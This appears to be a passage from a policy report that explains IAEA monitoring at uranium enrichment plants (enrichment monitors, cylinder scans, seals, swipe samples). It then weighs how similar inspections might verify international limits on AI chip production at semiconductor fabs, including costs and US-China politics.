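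## Unattended instruments and swipe samples

A resident inspector at a large enrichment plant would spend much of their time on repetitive measurements, which the IAEA can leave to instruments that run between visits. The agency also takes swipe samples of dust, which can show that a plant made HEU weeks or years earlier.

### Enrichment monitors on the pipes

An early instrument, the Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), was fixed to a product pipe and showed only whether the gas was LEU. Urenco had one at Capenhurst, but according to the IAEA's 2019 guide for designers, the plant had removed it and was waiting for a replacement.

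The later On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) gives a figure for the enrichment. Its designers drew on experience with CEMO and with the portable monitor that inspectors carry into the cascade hall, according to the conference abstract *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (2014). A detector on the pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235, and other sensors measure the pressure and temperature of the gas, as *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor* (2016) explains. In simplified form, the enrichment is

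E = k × (C − D) × T/P,

where C is the count rate, D is the part of it that comes from uranium stuck to the pipe wall, T is the absolute temperature, P is the pressure and k is a calibration constant for that pipe. Dividing by the pressure is necessary because denser gas gives off more gamma rays at the same enrichment.

The deposits are the hardest part, because their gamma rays are identical to those from the gas. Analysts estimate D by watching how the count rate changes with pressure. If the detector counts 100 gamma rays a second at normal pressure and 70 when the pressure halves, then half the gas accounts for 30 counts, so the gas supplied 60 of the original 100 and the deposits 40. Without this correction, gas enriched to 4.5 per cent would appear to be enriched to 7.5 per cent. The pressure may rarely change at a plant in steady operation, which makes the estimate less certain.

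The IAEA installed its first On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) at Natanz in Iran in January 2016, under the agreement that limited Iran to 3.67 per cent enrichment. Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016) report in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* that the agency had developed robust field units from American prototypes. Iran had the monitor disconnected in June 2022, as the agreement broke down, which shows that even a reliable instrument works only as long as the host government allows it.

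Walker and Goldston put the accuracy of OLEM's uranium-235 measurement at a few per cent. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* reports that a related Los Alamos monitor, in a trial with Urenco, was normally accurate to better than 1 per cent of the measured value, though some readings jumped. Either monitor is easily accurate enough to distinguish 5 per cent enrichment from 20 per cent.

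The position of the monitors matters more than their accuracy. The plan for a 4,000 tSWU/year plant puts 24 of them on the feed, product and tails headers of its eight units, outside the cascade hall. Each header combines the gas from ten cascades. If the operator withdrew HEU inside the hall, it would never reach a monitor.

### Load cells and cylinder scans

Load cells, which turn force into an electrical signal, can weigh cylinders continuously at the feed and withdrawal stations, much as the scales at Georges Besse II do. By combining these weights with OLEM readings instead of the plant's own enrichment measurements, the IAEA could calculate a balance for each unit in nearly real time.

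This would help in the misuse case that Walker and Goldston studied, in which the operator converts one unit to HEU production. The unit's normal flow would stop, and the load cells would show it. OLEM alone might miss this, because ordinary LEU left standing in the pipe would still give a normal enrichment reading. Detection would therefore depend on load cells that the IAEA doesn't fully control.

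Walker and Goldston suggest adding flow meters under IAEA seal. A simple kind measures the drop in pressure across a narrow section of pipe, but the operator has to cut into the pipe to fit it. A more complicated kind fires pulses of neutrons through the pipe wall to split a few uranium nuclei, then times how long the fragments take to reach a detector downstream.

An operator could still say that a stopped unit was under maintenance. So that inspectors don't have to visit every time, the same researchers propose electronic seals on the sample ports through which cascades could be reconnected. They also propose lasers that detect hydrogen fluoride over distances of more than 100 metres. This gas forms when uranium hexafluoride escapes into moist air, so an unusual release might mean that somebody had opened a pipe.

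An unattended cylinder verification station would measure uranium that has already left the process. The station is a platform with radiation detectors, load cells and cameras. Operators would set each cylinder on it for a few minutes on its way into or out of storage. Smith, Miller and colleagues tested a prototype outdoors for eight months at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina (*Viability Study for an Unattended UF6 Cylinder Verification Station*, 2016).

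The prototype carried two competing instruments. The Hybrid Enrichment Verification Array (HEVA) relies mainly on gamma rays, and the Passive Neutron Enrichment Meter (PNEM) on neutrons. Both infer the mass of uranium-235 in a cylinder from neutrons. Radiation from uranium-234 produces most of these neutrons by knocking them out of the surrounding fluorine. Centrifuges concentrate uranium-234 along with uranium-235, so a cylinder with more of one normally has more of the other.

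The unattended detectors pick up neutrons from the whole cylinder, whereas inspectors' handheld instruments measure less than 1 per cent of its volume. An operator could fool a handheld instrument by leaving the declared uranium near the wall and putting depleted uranium in the middle.

The table gives the typical difference (relative standard deviation) between the measured and declared values.

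| Measurement | All 229 typical cylinders | 66 from Urenco, New Mexico | 50 from Urenco, Capenhurst | IAEA target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, HEVA | 5.4% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 5.4–5.8% |
| Enrichment, PNEM | 10.6% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 5.4–5.8% |
| Uranium-235 mass, HEVA | 7.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Uranium-235 mass, PNEM | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

Both instruments did well when the team calibrated them for a single plant. They did worse on the mixed group because the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 varies between plants. PNEM overestimated the enrichment of one cylinder from a gaseous diffusion plant by 15 per cent, but it flagged the cylinder as unusual.

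The trial was a poorer test of feed and tails. HEVA's results for two of the three natural-uranium cylinders were off by more than 30 per cent, and the trial included no depleted cylinders. The load cells also failed for part of the trial, so the team calculated enrichment using the operator's declared weights, which a real station could not rely on.

From these errors, Smith and colleagues calculated that a single neutron scan with PNEM could detect the replacement of about 8 per cent of a product cylinder's contents with depleted uranium. For HEVA, the figure was about 13 per cent. Both figures assume a 90 per cent chance of detection and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The team chose the false-alarm rate rather than measuring it. At a plant that handles 1,500 cylinders a year, it would mean about 15 false alarms.

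A single scan of each product cylinder would not detect the replacement of 1 per cent of its contents. At a 4,000 tSWU plant, replacing that much in every cylinder would give the operator about 250 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, more than three SQ. Repeated scans are much better at detecting substitution. Eighteen PNEM scans of four cylinders varied by less than 0.2 per cent, so a second scan before shipment might reveal a substitution of even less than 0.5 per cent made since the first. It would not reveal a substitution made before the first scan.

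### Cameras and seals

An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time whenever somebody opens the loop. An inspector can compare those times with the operator's records.

Small details of the building can defeat both cameras and seals. A crane may block a camera's view, or the lights may be off at night. Sealing a door doesn't help if someone can unscrew its hinges from outside. In its guide, the IAEA asks designers to make attachment points part of the original structure, because an operator could cut off a bracket welded on later and replace it without breaking the seal.

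### Trusting equipment in somebody else's plant

The operator's staff are alone with these instruments for most of the year, so the IAEA puts its electronics in enclosures that show signs of tampering and gives them backup batteries. It can also have the instrument attach a digital signature to its data. The signature is a code calculated from the data and a secret key, so altering the data afterwards makes it invalid.

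A signature proves only that the data have not changed since the instrument signed them. If somebody has moved the detector to another pipe or put a false weight on a load cell, the instrument will still sign the misleading reading, so inspectors also check the detectors' positions, weigh known masses and take samples of the gas.

Equipment that the operator owns is harder to trust than the IAEA's own. The IAEA could require its own sensor beside each of the operator's, but that would be expensive. Adding authentication to commercial equipment after installation is difficult. The IAEA suggests that not every sensor needs authentication, because operator data still add confidence when they agree with an independently authenticated source. For example, the weight a cylinder gains at a withdrawal station should match the result on a scale that inspectors have tested. Agreement between two of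 the operator's sensors is much weaker evidence, since the same person could have falsified both.

The operator also has reason to distrust equipment that foreign inspectors bring in, because it might record more than they say. Both sides usually need to examine a device before it is installed, and after that neither can be left alone with it unless it is sealed.

### Reducing the answer to pass or fail

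Walker and Goldston suggest that each instrument might need to send only two bits roughly every six hours, to avoid revealing how an operator runs its cascades. One bit would indicate whether the instrument was working, and the other would indicate whether operation was normal or a person needed to check.

Twenty-four monitors, each reporting four times a day, would produce about 35,000 reports a year, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would mean almost one false alarm a day. Inspectors would soon stop responding to the alarms, and the operator would soon refuse to let them in to check.

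Random error need not cause many false alarms. If a monitor's standard error is 2 per cent of the reading, it is about 0.1 percentage points at 5 per cent enrichment. An alarm set at 5.5 per cent would be five standard errors away, and if all 24 monitors had similar margins, random error would cause a false alarm about once a century. In practice, deposits, failed sensors and sudden jumps in readings are likely to cause nearly all false alarms.

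The IAEA would lose information because of this secrecy. A pass/fail monitor would not show enrichment rising gradually from 4 to 5.4 per cent, and an operator who learned the threshold could stay just below it. Analysts in Vienna could not use the pass/fail results to calculate a material balance, which requires actual weights and enrichments. They also could not distinguish a real change from a growing deposit without sending somebody to the plant.

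One remedy is to keep the detailed data at the plant under a joint seal and let inspectors read them there, with the operator present, after an alarm. But Walker and Goldston expect that operators may also want to limit how much data the instruments store. If an instrument erased its readings after each answer, nobody could later find out what had caused an alarm.

### Dust on a cloth

Pass/fail monitors and cameras cover only the places where they are installed. Since 1996, inspectors have also wiped surfaces in enrichment plants to check for traces of uranium enriched above the declared level. Whenever staff disconnect a cylinder or open a pipe, small amounts of uranium hexafluoride can escape and form solid particles of uranyl fluoride in the air.

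The inspector puts on fresh gloves, rubs a small, clean cotton square over a surface and seals it in a bag. At the laboratory, analysts transfer the particles to a disc and look for uranium. In one method, a beam of ions knocks atoms off each particle and a magnet sorts them by mass, which gives the particle's enrichment. Another method first exposes the particles to neutrons in a reactor. The particles richest in uranium-235 leave the most tracks in a plastic film, and analysts pick these out and measure them one at a time.

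The method is so sensitive because it measures particles individually. One particle at 90 per cent enrichment among 10,000 of the same size at 4.5 per cent would raise the average by less than 0.01 percentage points, which would go unnoticed in a measurement of the whole sample, but the particle would be unmistakable when measured alone.

A uranyl fluoride particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 2.6 trillionths of a gram of uranium. This is more than six billion atoms, more than enough for a mass spectrometer to measure. One milligram of escaped uranium could form nearly 400 million such particles, which settle in cracks, on cables and in ventilation ducts, and travel on shoes and tools. To avoid detection, an operator would have to remove almost all of them, because the laboratory needs to find only a few. Scrubbing a room also moves dust around, and inspectors may ask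 about recent repainting.

Swipe samples are therefore a strong deterrent to making HEU in a declared plant, but the results are slow to arrive. The IAEA had its results from Fordow within 29 days, though the wait is often months, according to PNNL's *Onsite Aerosol Collection and Analysis for Uranium Enrichment Safeguards*. PNNL is developing an instrument that would collect airborne particles, vaporise them with a laser and measure their isotopes, all at the plant.

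A particle also reveals little about how much HEU the plant made, or when. Analysts can in principle date uranium, because uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 at a known rate, but a particle of the size above, enriched to 90 per cent, would gain only about 180 thorium atoms a year. Swipes would not help inspectors detect undeclared LEU, because its particles look like any others in the plant.

### Particles from somewhere else

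The same sensitivity can lead inspectors to suspect a plant that has done nothing wrong. In 2003, they found HEU particles at Natanz, and Iran said the particles came from used centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. The IAEA took about two years to check this, using parts that Pakistan provided for comparison in 2005. It concluded that the evidence tended, on balance, to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles.

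Cylinders can also carry particles from one plant to another. Five of the cylinders in the Westinghouse trial contained uranium from Soviet weapons material, which Russian plants had diluted for reactor fuel. A speck of HEU on such a cylinder would not be surprising. Inspectors can also bring in contamination if they reuse equipment from another site.

Inspectors limit these mistakes by taking samples before a new plant starts work and comparing later results with them. They can also check whether particles occur only on imported parts or throughout the building, and whether new ones keep appearing. An HEU particle is good evidence that HEU existed somewhere, but inspectors need the other evidence to decide where.

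### A centrifuge plant for practice

A commercial operator has little reason to let researchers interrupt production to test an instrument. Urenco has provided an alternative by converting a decommissioned centrifuge plant at Capenhurst into a centre for testing safeguards equipment and training inspectors. Urenco's *Centre of excellence for non-proliferation and safeguards announced* (2024) lists the IAEA and the British, Dutch, German and American governments as its partners. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* described the centre as the only facility of its kind and gave 2025 as the expected date for full operation.

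A team from PNNL visited Capenhurst in August 2025 to test the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor, a possible successor to OLEM. According to PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026), the sensor weighs less than 30 pounds (about 14 kilograms) and places detectors behind two kinds of shield. The shields give the detectors different views of the pipe, so the sensor can measure the gas and the deposits in the pipe separately in real time. The team had already tested it in a laboratory, but planned to run it at Capenhurst for months so that deposits could build up in the pipes.

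The centre could also be used to measure d, the chance that inspectors notice a change during a visit, at least for Urenco's type of plant. Real inspections cannot measure this. At the centre, staff could add a valve or move a pipe without telling the inspectors, then count how often the inspectors notice.

The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) lists better safeguards for enrichment plants among 17 top priorities for outside support. The agency also wants to measure the flow of uranium hexafluoride without intruding on the process, and to detect HEU production in real time at plants declared to make only LEU. It needs more laboratory capacity for swipe samples, ways to date the uranium in them, and faster detection of tampering with unattended equipment.

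Ten years after the first OLEM went into service, the IAEA is still trying to achieve real-time detection of HEU. Part of the reason is that the regular budget pays for inspections, but the agency depends heavily on voluntary contributions to develop new equipment.

### Instruments in a fab

No fab uses instruments like these to check an agreement on chips, so any account of how they would work there is inference. Cameras, seals and counters at entrances and exits would be the easiest to adapt. An inspectorate could film the doors where pods leave, count the wafers in each pod and seal it until it reached the packaging plant. Equipment in modern fabs already uses optical sensors to detect which slots in a pod hold wafers, and a counter could use the same method.

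Inspectors would find it harder to make sure nothing left by another route. Unlike uranium, a wafer is not radioactive, and it would fit in a shoulder bag. They would need cameras on the staff exits and emergency doors too, and probably X-ray scanners for bags. To protect their own secrets, many foundries already search people on their way out, but the inspectorate could not rely on guards who worked for the foundry it was checking.

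Seals would also be useful on machines and masks. A seal on an idle lithography machine would show whether anybody had started using it. A seal on a mask cabinet would record when staff opened the cabinet, and inspectors could compare those times with the declared production of each chip. The foundry could evade this check by making a second set of masks, so the mask shop would need monitoring too.

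For machines in use, inspectors could compare the foundry's logs with an independent measurement, such as power use. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine draws roughly a megawatt, and a sealed meter on its supply cable would reveal nothing about the recipe. Someone would first have to establish whether the power changes enough during printing to show how many wafers the machine has processed.

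A pass/fail monitor for chips is further off. Enrichment is a single physical quantity with an agreed limit, and the owner cannot disguise it by redesigning the product. Nobody has established an equivalent measure for chips. Computing speed is closer than chip area to what an agreement would limit, but to measure it, inspectors would have to power up the chip and run a test program. The owner could switch off some of the chip's circuits before the test and restore them later.

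A camera with trained software might recognise the dense, repeated arithmetic units of an AI processor and display only "covered" or "not covered". It would need to be extremely reliable, because at a fab that starts 360,000 wafers a year, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would stop about ten wafers a day. Somebody would have to examine each of those wafers closely enough to see the customer's design. Designers might also change the layout until the software no longer recognised it, much as an enrichment plant operator could exploit a known enrichment threshold.

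Swipe sampling has no close counterpart in chip fabs, because prohibited and permitted chips leave the same residues on the same machines. If an agreement banned a whole manufacturing process that used an unusual metal, traces of that metal might show that a fab had used the process, but not which chip it had made.

The lasting evidence is in the chips. Inspectors who found an undeclared processor in a data centre could open it, read any markings and compare it with the foundry's declarations. This might expose cheating years later, but only if inspectors had access to data centres. Even then, the owner could keep the chips somewhere inspectors never went.

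### A retired fab as a test site

Governments could test many of these ideas before asking a working foundry to accept them. A retired fab would serve the same purpose as the centre at Capenhurst. Staff could hide undeclared pods, swap labels and add wafers to half-full pods while inspectors tried to find them. These tests would replace the assumed detection rates with measured ones and show foundries what each instrument recorded about their processes.

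The site could test counters, cameras and track scanners by moving blank or scrapped wafers between machines, without making working chips. This would save most of the cost of gases, masks and maintenance. But the site would need to be a plant for 300-millimetre wafers with overhead carriers. Many retired fabs are older and use smaller wafers, which staff often move by hand.

Tests of lithography logs or chip recognition would need newer machines than a retired fab is likely to have. A shared research line, such as the one at imec in Belgium, might suit these tests better. Many chip companies and equipment makers already work there under confidentiality agreements, although they would have to agree to let inspectors practise around their experiments.

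## Who would have to accept such a regime for chip fabs

Tests at a retired fab could show whether counters and scanners work, but the owners of working fabs would still have to allow the equipment into their plants. Six governments had to agree to the 1983 settlement, and they either owned centrifuge programmes or supervised the companies that did. A chip agreement would need more parties, because the fab, the makers of its machines and the designers of its chips may all be in different countries. Its most important members would be the United States and China, which are rivals.

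### Published proposals for inspecting fabs

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an agreement under which states declare their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. He considers ways a state might secretly make extra chips and suggests measures against each.

| How a state might make extra chips | Measures Baker suggests |
|---|---|
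| Under-report the output of declared machines | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on purchases of materials, permanent monitoring of the fab's exits |
| Hide machines inside a declared fab | Searches for undeclared machines, checks of the building against its declared design, checks on purchases, monitoring of entrances and exits |
| Build a secret fab | Satellites and other national intelligence, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspect sites |

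Most of these measures have counterparts in IAEA practice, but permanent monitoring of a factory's exits comes from US-Soviet missile treaties. Baker mentions centrifuges only briefly, as evidence that states will tolerate inspectors and cameras near secret designs. He also borrows the holding period used with mailbox declarations, but applies it to data centres. Operators would have to keep chips for a minimum time, so they could not claim that the ones an inspector asked to see had just left.

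Baker calls the scheme "not a policy suggestion". He chose measures similar to ones states had already accepted, to show that a reliable system was possible. He tentatively concludes that it is, because a state gathering many chips at a secret site would have to evade at least five layers of detection. This probably overstates the protection, since a government could remove several layers at once by expelling inspectors from its fabs. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, a very large user of AI chips, although he does not claim that the paper represents the company's views.

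*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists fab inspections as one of ten verification methods. Inspectors would count lithography machines or measure floor space to estimate the most chips a fab could make. They would also check some chips, perhaps unfinished ones, for any hardware controls the agreement required. The estimate would be easy to make, but a fab could stay within it and still produce many undeclared chips. In the earlier example, a fab with seven lithography machines and about 2 per cent of spare capacity could make nearly twelve significant quantities of undeclared chips a year.

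Wasil and colleagues cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the body preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as precedents. The chemical weapons inspectorate is the better model because it regularly visits commercial plants that, like chip fabs, have trade secrets. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has used its right to inspect. The paper cites the IAEA for its seals and its use of satellite images, but does not discuss enrichment plants. It also warns that on-site inspections may require the suspected country's permission.

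Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs their top feasibility rating, "High". They estimate that it would take less than a year to design and introduce, and note that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. The rating means only that they know of no major technical obstacle. All their ratings assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they describe as "very optimistic assumptions", and they have low confidence in most of the estimates. The six governments that agreed on a safeguards approach for enrichment plants took 27 months to do so, even though they were all allies or close partners.

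*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. One is the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit. The AI counterpart would be a confidential inventory of a data centre's hardware, which Krawec rates as low in feasibility because no organisation has the power to demand it. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of AI chips and their owners highly, but they assumed that governments already wanted one, whereas Krawec asked who could require it, so the ratings do not really conflict. The tools that Krawec considers more feasible, a database of public information and voluntary reporting by AI developers, would not require anyone to open a fab to inspectors.

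The most ambitious proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and track new chips from the time they are made. Anyone with computing power equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors in one place would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The researchers acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and they wrote in late 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

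A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would make a fab inspector's job much harder. At the speeds and yields assumed earlier, about 143 B200 processors could reach it in 90 days, and their chips would come from fewer than seven wafers. A foundry could carry those wafers in a single pod, which random checks would probably miss. An agreement with this threshold would therefore have to rely heavily on data-centre inspections.

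### What the centrifuge owners got in return

The Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliged West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia to accept safeguards, so the talks of 1980 to 1983 concerned only how inspectors would do their work. No treaty obliges anyone to accept inspectors in a chip fab. Governments would have to negotiate the obligation and the inspection methods together, and a company that disliked the methods could lobby against the whole agreement.

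Safeguards also put no limit on how much reactor fuel a plant may sell. Urenco could add centrifuge halls and win customers as long as it declared what it was doing. Inspection helped the business, because Australia and Canada, two of the largest uranium exporters, require safeguards on the uranium they sell. If AI chip production were capped, a foundry would have to accept inspectors and also give up sales of what may be its most profitable product. An agreement to count chips without capping them would be much closer to the 1983 agreement on enrichment plants.

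According to Baker, states in past negotiations over nuclear safeguards worried most about inspections at the stages of the supply chain in which they led. Large uranium and thorium producers opposed safeguards on mining, and Japan wanted especially strict secrecy rules for inspectors. By the same logic, Taiwan would be most cautious about access to fabs, the Netherlands about lithography machines, and the United States about chip designs.

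### The governments and companies involved

Taiwan probably has the most to lose. Many Taiwanese see other countries' dependence on TSMC as one reason those countries might help defend the island. A limit on production would reduce TSMC's income and perhaps that dependence. China rejects any treaty that treats Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan might have to open its fabs under an agreement it had no vote on. It might accept this under American pressure, or in exchange for a limit that also restrained Chinese production.

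South Korea, Japan and the United States would want equal terms for their own foundries, as the centrifuge owners did. Equal terms would be harder to define if the regime limited production, because negotiators would have to divide up a market, which those of 1983 never had to do. Quotas based on each company's past output would preserve TSMC's lead and leave Samsung, Intel and Rapidus little room to grow. Equal quotas would require TSMC to close production lines while its competitors expanded.

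ASML could be unusually helpful to inspectors, because its engineers maintain its lithography machines at customers' fabs. Its sales and service records would let inspectors count the machines without relying on the foundry. In return, ASML and the Dutch government might want a single international rule to replace the export restrictions that now change under American pressure. But a limit on chips would reduce demand for new machines.

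Nvidia and other chip designers would lose sales under a limit, and inspectors might learn the size of their orders. Governments could offer them easier exports in return. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China, or 13 per cent of its revenue, even though American rules already kept its best products out. If inspectors could verify where chips went, the United States might let companies sell more of them abroad. The offer would be worth less if China preferred to buy from its own manufacturers.

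### What inspection would cost

The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, and its inspectors spent about 14,000 days a year in the field. That works out to about €10,700 per day in the field, including the cost of laboratories, analysts and headquarters.

Suppose an inspectorate covered 20 fabs, sending four people to each for three days every month and ten people for five days to take an annual inventory. That comes to 194 inspector-days per fab and 3,880 in total, which would cost about €42 million at the IAEA's rate. Staffing one exit post day and night takes about five people, so permanently monitoring four exits at each fab would take 400 more people. At an assumed €200,000 each, they would add €80 million, bringing the total to about €122 million a year.

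This is nearly as much as the IAEA spends on safeguards worldwide, but it is small for the chip industry. If each of the 20 fabs made 36,000 covered wafers a year, like the fab in the earlier examples, a fee of about €170 per wafer would pay for the whole inspectorate. The foundry charges around $20,000 per wafer. Inspecting packaging plants, mask shops and suppliers might double or triple the fee without making it a serious burden.

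Interruptions could cost much more. One lost day at the example fab would delay about 99 covered wafers, enough for some 2,100 processors. At $30,000 each, those processors represent about $62 million of the customer's sales, more than a year of visits to all 20 fabs would cost. Hiring more inspectors would therefore make sense if it kept production running.

Baker estimates that inspections of nuclear power facilities cost about 0.002 per cent of world output, assuming that they lose two days of production a year. His figure for data centres is 0.006 per cent, on assumptions he intended to be pessimistic. These figures do not apply directly to fabs. Enrichment plants keep running during an inspection, and an inspectorate would presumably have to promise foundries that they could do the same.

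### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China lack the trust that helped the allies reach agreement in 1983, but so did the American and Soviet governments in 1987, when they agreed to inspect each other's missile factories. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one plant on the other's territory. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile with a stage that closely resembled one from a banned missile, so the Americans installed a machine to X-ray large containers leaving the plant. American inspectors stayed until 2009, in the later years under another treaty, START I.

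Votkinsk shows that rivals can accept permanent inspection, and that inspectors can distinguish a banned product from a similar permitted one without entering the workshops. A fab would be harder to inspect, because one person can carry a pod of 25 wafers, whereas missiles leave on railway wagons. The United States and the Soviet Union also each opened one factory and did not compete for the same missile customers. Most leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so China would be asking to see many more advanced plants than it could offer in return. A Chinese inspector at TSMC might also see the kind of know-how that export controls are meant to keep from China.

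An international inspectorate that reported only its conclusions, as the IAEA usually does, would protect Taiwan's secrets better, but Beijing and Washington would have to accept conclusions they could not check. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives special weight to the two governments' own verification efforts. The governments would find these easier to trust, but fab owners would find them harder to accept.

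Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States may not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls preserve its lead and its companies can keep their models from being stolen. It could then rely on its own laws to regulate the most advanced developers. China has less reason to wait, because its rivals make far more AI chips than it does. But an agreement that froze production at present levels would make that disadvantage permanent, so China would probably demand room to catch up.

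American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. As of October 2026, the two governments have no public agreement that would let inspectors into a fab or require either side to declare its chips.

Baker's history of nuclear verification suggests that a first agreement could be modest. The IAEA's earliest safeguards system covered only research and experimental reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites before they allowed inspections. But the IAEA gained much wider powers only after Iraq came close to making a bomb. Governments that began with a weak chip agreement might not strengthen it until somebody exploited its gaps.

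### When a government shuts inspectors out

Iran has shown how quickly a government can halt inspections. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In early July, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which withdrew its inspectors. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones.

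The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors normally check such material every month. In November 2025 the agency reported that the check was long overdue. Inspectors had still not made it when renewed attacks in February 2026 halted almost all of their remaining work in Iran.

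Iran's treaty obligation to accept inspectors did not keep them at the most important sites. Other governments may also notice that admitting inspectors did not protect Iran from attack. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the first Israeli strikes, and Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to prepare the way for them. Fabs are so large and well known that inspectors would not be revealing their locations, but a government might worry that inspectors would reveal where its data centres are.

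Inspections have a good record while they are in place. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq planned to do so after it invaded Kuwait. Supporters of inspection can also argue that expelling the inspectors serves as a warning.

The value of that warning depends on how often an honest government would also expel inspectors. Suppose that other countries think there is a 10 per cent chance that a government is cheating, and that a cheating government would expel inspectors 90 per cent of the time. If an honest government would do so only 2 per cent of the time, an expulsion raises the estimated chance of cheating to 83 per cent. If the country has just been bombed, an honest government might expel them 60 per cent of the time, and the estimate rises only to 14 per cent. These figures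 are invented, but they show why Iran's decision revealed so little about its intentions.

Other governments also need time to react. The example fab finishes about 100 covered wafers a day, so once inspectors had left, the foundry could divert a significant quantity from its ordinary production within a week. The chips would then have to be packaged and tested and a model trained on them, so other governments would have about four months before it was ready. But a country that already had enough AI chips in its data centres could start training immediately.

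Even with a long warning, other governments may fail to stop a country that expels inspectors. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon almost four years later, in October 2006.

Supplier countries might have more influence over a fab than over an enrichment plant. Iran could build its own centrifuges, but leading-edge fabs need spare parts and visiting engineers from ASML, and specialised chemicals from Japan. Without these, production would probably suffer within months. A threat to cut them off would be strongest against Taiwan and South Korea. It would be weaker against China, whose fabs already operate under export controls and are replacing foreign suppliers. The United States could put heavy pressure on the Dutch and Japanese governments to let supplies to its fabs continue. The threat would therefore be least effective against China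 and the United States, the two countries whose withdrawal would do the most damage.
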